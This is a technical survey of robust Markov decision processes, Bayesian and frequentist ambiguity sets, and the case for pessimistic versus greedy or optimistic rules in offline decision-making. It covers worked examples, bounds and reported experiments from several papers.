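The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP as a set of states, actions, rewards, a starting distribution and transition probabilities. At each step the agent observes the state $s$, takes an action $a$, moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$, and collects a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the expected sum of discounted rewards, where a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for a discount factor $\gamma<1$. The value of a state is the return from starting there, and a value function gives the value of every state.

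A robust MDP replaces each unknown transition distribution with an ambiguity set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$, the set of distributions over which the planner takes a worst case. The robust value $\hat v$ solves

$$\hat v(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\big(r_{s,a}+\gamma\,p^{\mathsf T}\hat v\big),$$

where $p^{\mathsf T}\hat v$ is the expected value of the next state under $p$.

If every set contains the true distribution, $\hat v$ never exceeds the true value of the resulting policy. To prove this, let $M$ be the largest amount by which $\hat v$ exceeds the true value in any state. The worst case in each set is no better than the truth, so any excess in one state must come from an excess in the next states, discounted by $\gamma<1$. Hence $M\le\gamma M$, so $M\le 0$.

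The formula takes a separate worst case for each state and action. Uncertainty sets with this structure are called rectangular. They make planning fast but can widen the bound. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$. Suppose the planner knows only that $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin reaches the good state with probability 0.5, whatever $p$ is. But the worst-case probability over a rectangular set is only 0.3, because the set allows $p=0.3$ for the first action and $p=0.7$ for the second.

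### The Hoeffding set

Petrik and Russell compare several ways to build the sets from logged transitions. Each set contains every distribution within an $L_1$ distance $\psi$ of a central one, where the $L_1$ distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. The worst case in such a set moves up to $\psi/2$ of the probability from the best next states to the worst ones.

The Hoeffding set is centred on the observed frequencies. The derivation of its radius has three steps:

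1. The $L_1$ distance between the observed and true distributions is twice the largest error in the probability of any subset of next states. With $n$ observations, Hoeffding's inequality says that the error for one subset exceeds $\psi/2$ with probability at most $e^{-n\psi^2/2}$.
2. With $S$ states there are $2^S$ subsets, so a union bound multiplies this probability by $2^S$.
3. With $A$ actions there are $SA$ pairs of a state and an action, so a second union bound multiplies it by $SA$.

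Setting the total equal to $\delta$ gives

$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}}.$$

With 20 states, two actions, $\delta=0.1$ and 100 observations of each state-action pair, the logarithm is the sum of $\ln(1/\delta)=2.3$ for the confidence level, $\ln(SA)=3.7$ for the 40 pairs and $S\ln 2=13.9$ for the subsets of next states. The radius is 0.63, so the worst case can move 31% of the probability. Without the last term, the radius would be 0.35. Covering all 40 pairs therefore adds fairly little to the width, and most of it comes from covering every subset of next states.

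The radius grows with the square root of the number of states, $S$. The number of observations of each state-action pair must therefore grow in proportion to $S$ to keep the radius constant. The number of pairs also grows with $S$, so the whole dataset has to grow roughly as $S^2$.

The proof covers every subset because the planner doesn't know in advance which next states are good. Sometimes it knows their order, for example when more stock is never worse than less. Petrik and Russell show that $S$ can then replace $2^S$, which reduces the radius here from 0.63 to 0.42. They also ran this smaller set on problems where the order was uncertain, to see how much a sharper inequality could help at most.

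### The credible set

In the Bayesian version, Petrik and Russell centre the ball on the posterior mean and find its radius by sampling. For each state and action, they draw 1,000 distributions from the posterior, sort them by distance from the mean, and choose the smallest radius that leaves out a share of at most $\delta/(SA)$. With 40 state-action pairs and $\delta=0.1$, that share is 0.0025, so at most two draws can lie outside the ball. The radius then depends on a few extreme draws, although Petrik and Russell treat the sampling error as negligible in their theory.

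Their small example has three states and one action. From state 1, the true probabilities of moving to states 1, 2 and 3 are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The log has ten transitions: three to state 1, two to state 2 and five to state 3. The prior is Dirichlet(1,1,1), the uniform prior for three outcomes, so the posterior is Dirichlet(4,3,6).

Suppose that reaching state 1 is worth 1 and the other states are worth nothing, so the true value is 0.30. If this is the only unknown transition and $\delta$ is 0.10, the bounds are:

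| Bound | Type of guarantee | Protects | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding set, radius 0.94 | Frequentist | Every value function | 0 |
| Credible set, radius 0.50 | Bayesian | Every value function | 0.06 |
| Clopper–Pearson | Frequentist | This value function | 0.12 |
| Posterior quantile | Bayesian | This value function | 0.15 |

The Clopper–Pearson bound is higher than the bound from the credible set, even though it has to hold for every true probability. So the credible set's bound is low because it has to hold for every value function, and switching from a frequentist to a Bayesian guarantee does not change that. The Hoeffding set has a second problem, because even for state 1 alone, Hoeffding's inequality would subtract 0.34 from an observed rate of 0.3, giving a bound below zero.

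### Fitting the set to the value function

If the planner knew the values $v$ of the next states, it would need only the posterior quantile of $p^{\mathsf T}v$. But those values depend on the policy, the policy depends on the ambiguity set, and the set is what the planner is trying to build. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF ("robustification with sensible value functions"), gets around this by repetition:

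1. Start a list with one plausible value function, such as the one for the posterior mean.
2. For each state and action, and each $v$ on the list, compute the posterior quantile of $p^{\mathsf T}v$ at level $\delta/(SA)$.
3. Build the smallest ball that contains, for each $v$, at least one distribution with an expected value at or below that quantile.
4. Solve the robust MDP with these balls. If they are also cautious enough for the new value function, stop. Otherwise add it to the list and go back to step 2.

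The loop may never end, so Petrik and Russell switch to the credible set after 100 rounds.

An RSVF ball does not have to contain the true distribution. The three-state example uses two value functions, $(0,0,1)$ and $(2,1,0)$, whose posterior quantiles at $\delta=0.10$ are about 0.29 and 0.55. The first requires the ball to contain a distribution that gives state 3 a probability of at most 0.29, and the second requires one that gives it at least 0.45. The smallest ball that contains both has a radius of about 0.16, less than a third of the credible set's. The true distribution is well outside this ball, but the worst case over the ball is still a valid Bayesian bound for each value function.

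This works because, once the data are fixed, $\hat v$ is a fixed list of numbers and only the transition probabilities are uncertain, so a quantile for that one list is enough. Under a frequentist guarantee, the data are random, so $\hat v$ varies with the same errors that the bound has to cover. Petrik and Russell state that RSVF does not work when the user needs a frequentist guarantee.

### Guaranteed and true returns in the experiments

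Petrik and Russell measured the gap between the return each method guaranteed and the true return of the best policy. Their simplest test used a 95% confidence level and had one state leading to five others, worth 1 to 5. They drew the true probabilities from a uniform Dirichlet prior and simulated 200 datasets at each size, from 20 to 100 transitions.

The Hoeffding set left the largest gap, the credible set a smaller one and RSVF the smallest of the three. Planning with the mean probabilities left an even smaller gap but often overestimated the true value. The Hoeffding and credible bounds were never too high, while the RSVF bound was too high about 5% of the time, as intended.

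In a rough calculation with 100 transitions spread evenly over the five states, the estimated value is 3. The Hoeffding set gives a lower bound of about 2.3, the credible set about 2.5 and the posterior quantile about 2.8. RSVF reproduces the posterior quantile in this one-step problem.

Two other tests used full MDPs, with 20 to 100 observations per state. In RiverSwim, a small benchmark about a swimmer in a current, the prior was uniform and the level was 95%. Over 100 repetitions, the credible set was only slightly better than the Hoeffding set, and RSVF was much better than both. The other problem was pest control, with 20 population levels and a decision each period about whether to pay for treatment. Here the prior included knowledge of population growth, and the credible set gained more from it. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel and Petrik, 2018) reported an earlier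 version of this experiment, in which RSVF's bounds were tighter than the credible set's by almost a factor of two.

In both full MDPs, the robust methods never gave a bound above the true return, although the target allowed this in 5% or 10% of cases, so even RSVF was more cautious than necessary. Russel and Petrik attribute this to the union bound over states, the approximate construction of the balls and the rectangular structure.

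Suppose a return is the sum of ten independent contributions, each with a normal posterior and a standard deviation of 1. The 5% quantile of the sum is 5.2 below its mean. A planner who instead takes a separate quantile for each contribution, at level 0.05/10, and adds them gets a bound 25.8 below the mean. This bound is much lower because it is the return if all ten contributions turn out badly together.

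These tests favor the Bayesian methods, since the simulated truths were compatible with the priors. Petrik and Russell also kept the Hoeffding sets from being even wider by treating any transition missing from the data as impossible. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it removes the guarantee for rare transitions, including any disaster that has not happened yet.

### Protecting one policy or all of them

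A toy case shows how the extra width can affect a decision. Suppose there are eleven models of the world. One is benign and has a posterior probability of 0.60. The other ten, numbered 1 to 10, have 0.04 each. There are also ten policies, and policy $i$ is disastrous only if model $i$ is true.

At $\delta=0.05$, no policy looks disastrous by its own posterior quantile, because each has only a 4% chance of disaster. But a set of models that holds at least 95% of the posterior probability can leave out only one of the ten dangerous models, since leaving out two would reduce the total to 92%. An agent that takes the worst case over this set therefore rejects nine of the ten policies, all except the one whose dangerous model happened to be left out.

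The conflict depends on $\delta$. At 0.03, both methods reject all ten policies. At 0.08, the quantiles accept all ten, but the set can leave out two models, so it rejects eight policies. The set can accept all ten only if $\delta$ is at least 0.40.

The wider set supports a stronger claim. The probability that all ten policies are safe is 0.60, so if ten agents each followed a different policy, there would be a 40% chance that at least one caused a disaster. With the wider set, all ten worst-case values are valid together with probability 0.96.

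A single agent that chooses one policy from the posterior doesn't need this. Whichever policy it picks, the chance of disaster is 4%, because the posterior already takes account of the data that guided the choice. The 4% holds only if the prior is sound and the chooser knows nothing beyond the posterior. If someone with private knowledge of the true model recommends policy 3, the 4% no longer applies.

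A frequentist cannot rely on the posterior in this way, as the 87% failure rate with 40 options showed. A frequentist can instead use an ambiguity set that contains the true model in at least 95% of datasets, whatever that model is. In those datasets, the worst-case value is valid for every policy, including one chosen after studying the data or for a new set of rewards. A credible set also covers every policy, but its 95% is a posterior probability, so it does not guarantee 95% coverage for every possible true model. A Bayesian who uses a credible set to choose a single policy accepts a wider bound in return for protection that the choice does not require.

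For a one-step decision, a frequentist can avoid much of the width by splitting the data, using one half to select a policy and the other to bound its value. Halving the data multiplies a Hoeffding penalty by 1.4, whereas requiring all the bounds to hold at once multiplies it by 2.9 in the example with 20 states. However, the bound can't be used to choose the policy because it is computed after the policy is selected.

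### Later work on the percentile criterion

The direct alternative to an uncertainty set is the percentile criterion, which picks the policy whose return has the highest posterior quantile. *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) studies this criterion for MDPs with estimated parameters. Finding the best policy under it is NP-hard. Much of the later work instead uses robust MDPs to maximise a lower bound on the quantile.

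Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (*Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, 2019) show that the shape of the set matters more than its volume. The set's span is the difference between the highest and lowest expected next values it allows. The guaranteed return falls short of the best possible quantile by at most the largest span divided by $1-\gamma$. Behzadian and colleagues therefore reshape the ball to be narrow in the direction that affects value.

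An example from *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) shows how a worst-case bound can become too wide. There are three possible next states. The first two each have a reward of 0.25, the third has a reward of −1, and the posterior is Dirichlet(10,10,1). Most of the uncertainty is about how probability divides between the first two states, which doesn't matter because their rewards are the same. An ordinary credible ball still has to be large enough to cover this uncertainty, and the worst case then uses the whole radius to move probability to the third state. At $\delta=0.2$, Lobo and colleagues get a guarantee of 0.025 from the ball and 0.17 from the quantile, which they estimate from samples. The exact quantile is 0.153.

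Behzadian and colleagues tested reshaped sets on five problems at $\delta=0.05$. The table gives the shortfall of the guaranteed return as a fraction of the return expected under the mean model, for sets based on the $L_1$ distance:

| Problem | Bayesian, plain | Bayesian, reshaped | Frequentist, plain | Frequentist, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Machine replacement | 1.56 | 0.41 | 5.83 | 1.05 |
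| Pest population | 5.24 | 1.84 | 5.66 | 5.55 |
| Inventory | 0.97 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Cart-pole balancing | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Reshaping reduces the shortfall by a factor of 2.8 on average for the Bayesian sets and 1.6 for the frequentist ones. The frequentist average drops to about 1.1 without the machine replacement problem. The frequentist theorems require the user to choose the shape without using the data that set the radius. The experiments used the same data for both, so the guarantee stated for the last column does not strictly hold.

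Lobo and colleagues drop the explicit set. Their algorithm works through the states and gives each action the posterior quantile of its one-step value, at level $\delta/S$. They prove that, with plenty of data, any credible set must be wider than the set implied by these quantiles in at least one direction, by a factor of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,\,1-\alpha}}}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the failure probability for one state and action, the numerator comes from the chi-squared distribution, and the denominator is the matching normal quantile. At $\alpha=0.05$ the factor is 1.5 for three states, 3.3 for 20 and 6.7 for 100. The factor is large for many states because a region that holds 95% of a normal distribution in many dimensions must extend many standard deviations in at least one direction, while a bound in one chosen direction needs to extend only 1.645 standard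 deviations.

In Lobo and colleagues' inventory problem at $\delta=0.05$, the quantile algorithm's policy had a 5% quantile of return of 458, compared with 454 for the reshaped credible set, 370 for the plain credible set and 0 for the Hoeffding set. The order was the same on pest control. In RiverSwim, the quantile algorithm did about as well as the credible sets. Every policy was scored by its quantile over held-out draws from the posterior, which is the Bayesian criterion itself, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would compare under a wrong prior. A method that aims closer to the average return, and has no such guarantee, did slightly better on inventory, at 461.

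The quantile algorithm still divides $\delta$ among the states and ignores correlations between their uncertainties, so its result also remains below the true quantile of the return. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is hard to fix. Dynamic programming makes planning fast by computing the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The paper shows that, under mild conditions, this works for just three of the criteria that depend only on the probability distribution of a policy's return: the worst case, the best case and the average. Computing the exact quantile therefore requires a slower method, and a planner who keeps using dynamic programming has to accept some extra width, however good the prior and however tight the inequalities.

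## Does minimax regret favour pessimism?

Wide bounds would be worth their cost if pessimistic rules chose better options. Whether they do depends on how one scores a rule. For a fixed truth $\theta$, the expected regret of a rule is

$$R(\text{rule},\theta)=\mu^*-\mathbb E_\theta\big[\mu_{\text{chosen}}\big],$$

where $\mu^*$ is the value of the best option and the average runs over the datasets that $\theta$ could produce. Most rules have low expected regret for some truths and high expected regret for others. Minimax regret scores each rule by its largest expected regret over all truths and picks the rule with the lowest score.

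Maximising the worst-case reward depends only on how badly each option could turn out, while minimax regret also includes the loss from rejecting an option that would have been good. The two aims can lead to different rules even in very simple problems.

### One treatment and a known alternative

Suppose a government must decide whether to enrol everyone in a job-training programme. The average benefit $\theta$ is unknown and may be negative, and doing nothing is worth zero. A trial gives an estimate $Y$, which is normal with mean $\theta$ and known standard deviation $\sigma$.

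The best rule under the worst-case criterion, taken over all possible values of $\theta$, is never to enrol anyone, whatever the trial result. Any rule that sometimes enrols people has a negative expected reward for some negative $\theta$, while enrolling no one always yields zero. A less extreme version takes the worst case only over values of $\theta$ that are plausible given the data. At the 5% level, the lower confidence bound is $Y-1.645\sigma$, so this version enrols people only if $Y$ exceeds $1.645\sigma$.

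*Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) shows that minimising worst-case regret, instead of maximising worst-case reward, can lead to the greedy decision. With a symmetric interval from $Y-c$ to $Y+c$, the government's worst-case regret from running the programme is $c-Y$, or zero if the whole interval is positive. Its worst-case regret from doing nothing is $Y+c$, or zero if the whole interval is negative. Running the programme therefore has the smaller worst-case regret exactly when $Y$ is positive, which is also when the greedy rule would run it. This condition doesn't depend on $c$, so an 80% interval and a 99% interval lead to the same decision.

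The expected regret of both rules is easy to compute. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, reviews work by Tetenov on rules that treat if $Y$ exceeds a threshold $T$. Such a rule errs in one of two ways:

$$R=\begin{cases}\theta\,\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{T-\theta}{\sigma}\right) & \text{if }\theta>0\ \text{(it may withhold a good treatment)},\\[2ex] |\theta|\,\Phi\!\left(\dfrac{\theta-T}{\sigma}\right) & \text{if }\theta\le 0\ \text{(it may give a harmful one)},\end{cases}$$

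where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Very small effects cost little even if the rule gets them wrong, and the rule rarely gets very large effects wrong, so the regret peaks in between. For $T=0$ the peak is at an effect of $0.75\sigma$ in either direction, where the rule errs in 23% of datasets. For $T=1.645\sigma$ the peak is at a benefit of about $1.46\sigma$, which the rule forgoes in 57% of datasets.

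| Rule | Largest expected regret from withholding a good treatment | Largest expected regret from giving a harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| Treat if $Y>0$ | $0.17\sigma$ | $0.17\sigma$ |
| Treat if $Y>1.645\sigma$ | $0.84\sigma$ | $0.008\sigma$ |
| Never treat | No limit | 0 |

No rule can have a maximum regret below $0.17\sigma$. To see this, suppose the effect is either $+0.75\sigma$ or $-0.75\sigma$, with equal probability. The best response to this prior is to treat if $Y$ is positive, which has an average regret of $0.17\sigma$. Any other rule has an average regret at least this large, so its regret must be at least $0.17\sigma$ in one of the two cases.

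Minimax regret therefore favours the greedy rule here, since the pessimistic rule's largest regret is about five times as high. But this comparison treats harm and missed benefit of the same size as equally bad. Opocher reports that the 5% rule becomes the minimax choice if regret from giving a harmful treatment counts about 102 times as much as regret from withholding a good one. For a 1% rule the weight is about 970. Justifying a conventional significance level by minimax regret means defending weights of this size, which may be reasonable when the possible harm is catastrophic but hardly for a training programme.

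### Many options with unequal data

In the training example only one option was uncertain. Xiao and colleagues study $k$ options, where option $i$ has $n_i$ observations with noise of standard deviation one, and all true values lie between 0 and 1. Their rules choose the option with the highest index

$$\hat\mu_i+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the option's average. Besides the greedy rule ($\alpha=0$) and pessimistic rules (negative $\alpha$), this family includes optimistic rules, which have a positive $\alpha$ and pick the option with the highest upper confidence bound. Optimism is standard when a learner can try an option and learn from the result, but it looks perverse for a single choice from a fixed dataset.

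Xiao and colleagues first prove that no rule can do very well in the worst case. If the options are numbered from the least observed to the most observed, every rule has a largest expected regret of at least

$$c\,\max_{m}\sqrt{\frac{\max(1,\ln m)}{n_m}}$$

for some constant $c$. With $m=1$ this is the training problem again. Let the least observed option, with $n_{\min}$ observations, compete against an option of known value. The standard deviation of its average is $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, so every rule has a largest regret of at least $0.17/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$, provided $n_{\min}$ is at least three so that the values fit between 0 and 1. The logarithm appears if several options have similarly few observations, because one of them is then likely to look much better than it is.

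The matching upper bound holds for every $\alpha$ between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, where $\beta=\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$ and $\delta$ is a small number set by $k$ and $n_{\min}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every average is within $\beta/\sqrt{n_i}$ of the true value. The adjustment moves the index by at most another $\beta/\sqrt{n_i}$, so each index is within $2\beta/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ of the truth. The chosen option has the highest index, so its true value can fall below the best one only by the sum of two such errors:

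$$\mu^*-\mu_{\text{chosen}}\le\frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{n_{\min}}}.$$

The expected regret, including datasets in which some average is further off, is at most $12\sqrt{\ln(k/\delta)/n_{\min}}$. This matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, so pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules are all minimax optimal up to those factors. The proof does not depend on the sign of $\alpha$ and allows a different $\alpha$ for each option, so a rule that penalised some options and rewarded others at random would also qualify.

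This result mostly reflects how coarse the test is. With 100 options and at least 10,000 observations of each, $\beta$ is 3.62, and on a scale from 0 to 1 the upper bound is 0.31 and the simple lower bound is 0.0017. Rules with very different worst cases can fit between these bounds. In the training problem, for example, a penalty of 3.62 standard errors has a largest regret of $2.22\sigma$, 13 times that of the greedy rule. The two count as tied under the theorem because the penalty grows only with the square root of a logarithm.

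### Why no rule is best on every problem

Rules with similar worst-case regret can perform very differently on particular problems. Xiao and colleagues simulated two options, one with 100 observations and the other with 10, and varied the difference in their true values from −1 to 1. The pessimistic and optimistic rules each did best on half of the problems. The two rules are symmetric, since pessimism favours the option with more observations exactly as much as optimism favours the other.

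A calculation with these sample sizes shows how much is at stake. At $\delta=0.05$ the pessimistic rule takes the rarely observed option only if its average leads by 0.59. If the true difference is 0.5, the expected regrets are:

| Better option | Pessimistic | Greedy | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one with 100 observations | 0.0003 | 0.033 | 0.30 |
| The one with 10 observations | 0.30 | 0.033 | 0.0003 |

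The greedy rule never comes first, so a count of wins would rank it last, but its worst-case regret is about a ninth of the others'.

In online problems, where the learner keeps choosing and observing, some rules come close to the best achievable long-run regret on every problem separately. Xiao and colleagues prove that nothing similar exists for a fixed dataset. Their benchmark for each problem is the lowest regret that any minimax-optimal rule achieves on it, and they show that every rule misses this benchmark by an unlimited factor somewhere. The proof has three steps:

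1. Take rules for two options that choose option 1 if its average leads by at least $b/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$. For moderate values of $b$, positive or negative, all of them are minimax optimal up to a constant.
2. Construct two mirrored problems, with option 1 better in one and option 2 better by the same amount in the other. A rule that leans the right way has a tiny regret. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about tests between two hypotheses, no rule can have a lower error rate than the neutral rule ($b=0$) on both problems. So every rule does at least as badly as the neutral one on at least one of them.
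3. Compare the neutral rule's regret with that of the rule that leans the right way. The ratio grows without limit as data accumulate.

The ratio is about 125 in the example above and about 30,000 with ten times as many observations of each option, but with the larger sample the regrets are below one in a million. The published proof also keeps the difference between the options at one half or more as the data grow, so both regrets shrink exponentially. The theorem shows that no rule is best everywhere in relative terms, but the regrets being compared can be negligible.

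### Which options the log contains

Xiao and colleagues also simulated 100 options with true values spaced evenly up to 1, and ran each rule 500 times on data from four logging policies. The pessimistic rule had the lowest regret under the two policies that took 30% of the data from a single option, either the best or the tenth best, and spread the rest evenly. The optimistic rule had the lowest regret under the other two, one of which almost never chose the best option and the other almost never chose any of the ten best.

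Their upper bounds on regret explain the pattern. The pessimistic rule needs one good option with many observations. The optimistic rule needs many observations of every option that is worse than some good one, so that no bad option still looks promising. The greedy rule needs both.

The pessimistic condition is usually easier to meet. Suppose a random subset of $m$ options has unlimited data and the others have one observation each. The pessimistic rule's bound then depends on the best well-observed option, and the optimistic rule's bound depends on the worst of the others. Optimism can have the better bound only if every well-observed option is worse than every other option, which is true for just one subset of size $m$. With ten options and $m=5$ there are 252 subsets, so pessimism has the better bound in at least 99.6% of cases. With two options and $m=1$, this minimum is one half.

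Simulated regrets followed the same trend. For each number of options, Xiao and colleagues drew 100 sets of true values and, for each set, up to 100 random subsets of well-observed options, containing either a half or a quarter of the options. As the number of options grew, the share of problems on which the pessimistic rule did best rose quickly toward one.

This is the paper's best argument for pessimism, but it is no longer a minimax argument. The argument assumes that how often an option appears in the log is unrelated to how good it is. If people mostly logged what worked, the case for pessimism would be stronger. A log of failures, such as a list of drugs that did not cure a disease, would favour optimism.

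### A regret bound that depends only on the best option

There is a short proof that pessimism works when the best option is well observed. Suppose every true value $\mu_i$ lies within an error bar $b_i$ of its estimate $\hat\mu_i$. Write $p$ for the option with the highest $\hat\mu_i-b_i$ and $*$ for the best option. Then

$$\mu_p\;\ge\;\hat\mu_p-b_p\;\ge\;\hat\mu_*-b_*\;\ge\;\mu^*-2b_*.$$

The outer inequalities hold because the error bars are correct, and the middle one holds because the rule chose $p$. So the regret is at most twice the best option's error bar, however uncertain the other options are.

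Similar steps bound the regret of the other rules, but these bounds depend on the error bar of the chosen option. The greedy rule's regret is at most $b_*+b_{\text{chosen}}$, and the optimistic rule's is at most $2b_{\text{chosen}}$. An online learner can tolerate this dependence because trying an option shrinks its error bar. With a fixed dataset, the chosen option may have been observed only once, so its error bar may be wide and will not shrink.

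In the example from Chen and colleagues, the option with 1,000 observations had a penalty of 0.10 and the option with one observation had a penalty of 3.19. If the well-observed option is the better one, the pessimistic rule loses at most 0.20 as long as the error bars hold. The greedy rule's loss is bounded only by 3.29, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, extend this to sequential decisions, where each policy $\pi$ counts as an option. Let $g_\pi$ be the amount by which $\pi$ falls short of the best policy, $b_\pi$ the error bar of its value, and $\lambda$ the share of the error bar that the rule subtracts. Then, with high probability,

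$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\min_\pi\big[g_\pi+(1+\lambda)\,b_\pi\big]+(1-\lambda)\max_\pi b_\pi.$$

The minimum is small if the data cover a single good policy, but the data must cover every policy for the maximum to be small. For example, if the best policy has an error bar of 0.05 and some other policy has one of 0.9, the bound is 0.95 for the greedy rule ($\lambda=0$) and 0.10 for the fully pessimistic rule ($\lambda=1$).

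Since no policy's error bar exceeds the largest one, raising $\lambda$ cannot make this bound worse. Yet Buckman and colleagues say that the best $\lambda$ generally lies between the extremes, which is possible because the rule with the lowest upper bound on regret may not have the lowest regret.

They also argue that real tasks tend to look like the cases where greedy rules fail. Most policies are bad, good ones are rare, and a log covers only a tiny fraction of all policies. A greedy rule will therefore overestimate some poorly covered policy, which will probably be bad. This is plausible, but it is a prior belief about policies rather than a worst-case result. A Bayesian could put the same belief into the prior instead of adding a penalty.

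The experiments by Buckman and colleagues mostly agree with the theory. In a small grid world, they varied how close the logging policy was to optimal, and separately increased the dataset from one transition to 200,000. They also trained neural networks on 500,000 transitions from each of four simplified Atari games. Because they had no usable error bars for neural networks, they used a cruder form of pessimism in the games, which penalises departures from the logged behaviour. The greedy method did well on exploratory data and badly on data from a near-optimal player, while the pessimistic method could copy a good player and improve on a more exploratory one. The exception was Freeway, where the pessimistic method barely beat plain imitation, although the greedy method was close to optimal on data of intermediate quality.

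### A criterion under which pessimism wins

Xiao and colleagues turn the inequality into a formal criterion. They divide a rule's regret on each problem by the error of the best estimate of the best option's value, $\mu^*$, that someone could make if they already knew which option was best. A rule does well by this criterion if its regret is small whenever $\mu^*$ is easy to estimate. The pessimistic rule's largest ratio is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the total number of observations. For some sequences of sample sizes, the largest ratios of the greedy and optimistic rules grow faster than any constant multiple of $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

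In the example from Chen and colleagues, the greedy rule loses at least 0.075 no matter how often the better option has been observed. With 1,000 observations of that option, the typical error in its average is 0.025, so the ratio of loss to error is at least 3. With a million observations, the ratio is at least 94.

The criterion gives most weight to problems where the best option is well observed, and these suit pessimism. Dividing regret instead by the largest error bar among the worse options would make the optimistic rule win, because whenever that rule errs, its regret is at most twice the error bar of the option it chose. Xiao and colleagues therefore describe their result as a characterisation of pessimism, and it does not settle which problems should count most.

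### Why other papers call pessimism minimax optimal

Several earlier papers that claimed pessimism is minimax optimal take the worst case over different sets of problems from Xiao and colleagues, whose results seem to take away its special status. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, assume that the best option makes up at least a share $1/C^*$ of the data on average. With $N$ observations in total, the best option then has about $N/C^*$ or more, so its error bar is at most of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$. By the inequality above, the pessimistic rule's regret is also at most of this order. They prove that no rule can improve on this order if $C^*$ is at least 2.

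The greedy rule fails badly on this smaller set of problems. In one of their examples, the best option always pays 0.5, and the others pay 1 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing. With 20 of these others and one logged trial of each, at least one of them pays 1 in 99.7% of datasets. The greedy rule then picks an option that paid 1 and loses 0.25 in expected payoff, even if the log contains a million trials of the best option.

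Xiao and colleagues fix the number of observations of each option but let any option be the best, including the least observed. Worst-case regret occurs when the least observed option is the best, and no rule can reduce the regret much in that case. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari, 2025) resolves the apparent conflict in the same way. So anyone relying on the pessimistic guarantee needs some reason to think that the log contains plenty of data on a good option.

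Even with such a reason, pessimism isn't always best. If $C^*$ is below 2, the best option makes up more than half of the log, so one can pick the most common option and ignore the outcomes. With a share of two thirds and 100 observations, this rule's expected regret is at most 0.003, while the guarantee for the pessimistic rule is of order 0.12. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting of the penalty makes the pessimistic rule optimal both for $C^*$ below 2 and for larger values. If the best option can differ between at least two contexts, such as types of patient, a single setting does give the best possible order of regret for every $C^*$, up to logarithmic factors.

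### One choice or many

The results so far concern a single choice. Sentenac and colleagues study a learner that starts with $m$ logged observations and then acts for $T$ rounds, observing the result each time. For $T=1$, both the pessimistic and the optimistic rule are minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, as before, but as $T$ grows, only the optimistic rule remains so.

Suppose there are ten options, one with 910 logged observations and nine with 10 each. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the worst-case regret over 100,000 rounds is about 1,000 for the optimistic rule and 32,000 for the pessimistic one. The pessimistic rule can pass over the best option in the first round and never choose it later, because an option's lower bound doesn't change while the option goes unchosen.

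Pessimism does better when the comparison is with the logging policy, which chooses options in the same proportions as the log. This is often the comparison that matters to a company about to replace a system that already works. The earlier proof shows that the pessimistic rule falls short of any option $i$ by at most $2b_i$. If $b_i=\beta/\sqrt{m_i}$, averaging over the log's proportions $m_i/m$ gives

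$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;\sum_i\frac{m_i}{m}\cdot\frac{2\beta}{\sqrt{m_i}}=2\beta\,\frac{\sum_i\sqrt{m_i}}{m}.$$

In the example, the last fraction is 0.06, compared with $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, for the optimistic rule in a single round. If all ten options had 100 observations, both would be 0.10.

Sentenac and colleagues combine the optimistic and pessimistic rules. Their algorithm tracks how much reward it can be confident of having earned, relative to a benchmark slightly below the pessimistic rule's initial guarantee. It makes the optimistic choice when this margin is large enough to absorb a possible loss, and the pessimistic choice otherwise. They prove that it does nearly as well as the better of the two rules at any horizon. An agent that acts only once has no later round in which to use what it learns by exploring.

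### Posterior quantile or confidence bound

Minimax regret barely distinguishes between the two kinds of bound. In the example with 100 options and at least 10,000 observations of each, the theorem covers every adjustment between −3.62 and 3.62 standard errors. The 5% posterior quantile under a flat prior subtracts 1.645 standard errors, which is well inside that range. Confidence bounds that hold simultaneously with probability $1-\delta$, for the $\delta$ in the theorem, subtract 3.62 standard errors, which is at the edge.

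Informative priors usually qualify too. In the normal model with noise of standard deviation one, a prior with standard deviation $\tau$ moves the estimate from $\hat\mu_i$ toward the prior mean $\mu_0$ by

$$\frac{|\mu_0-\hat\mu_i|}{1+n_i\tau^2}\;\le\;\frac{|\mu_0-\hat\mu_i|}{2\tau}\cdot\frac1{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

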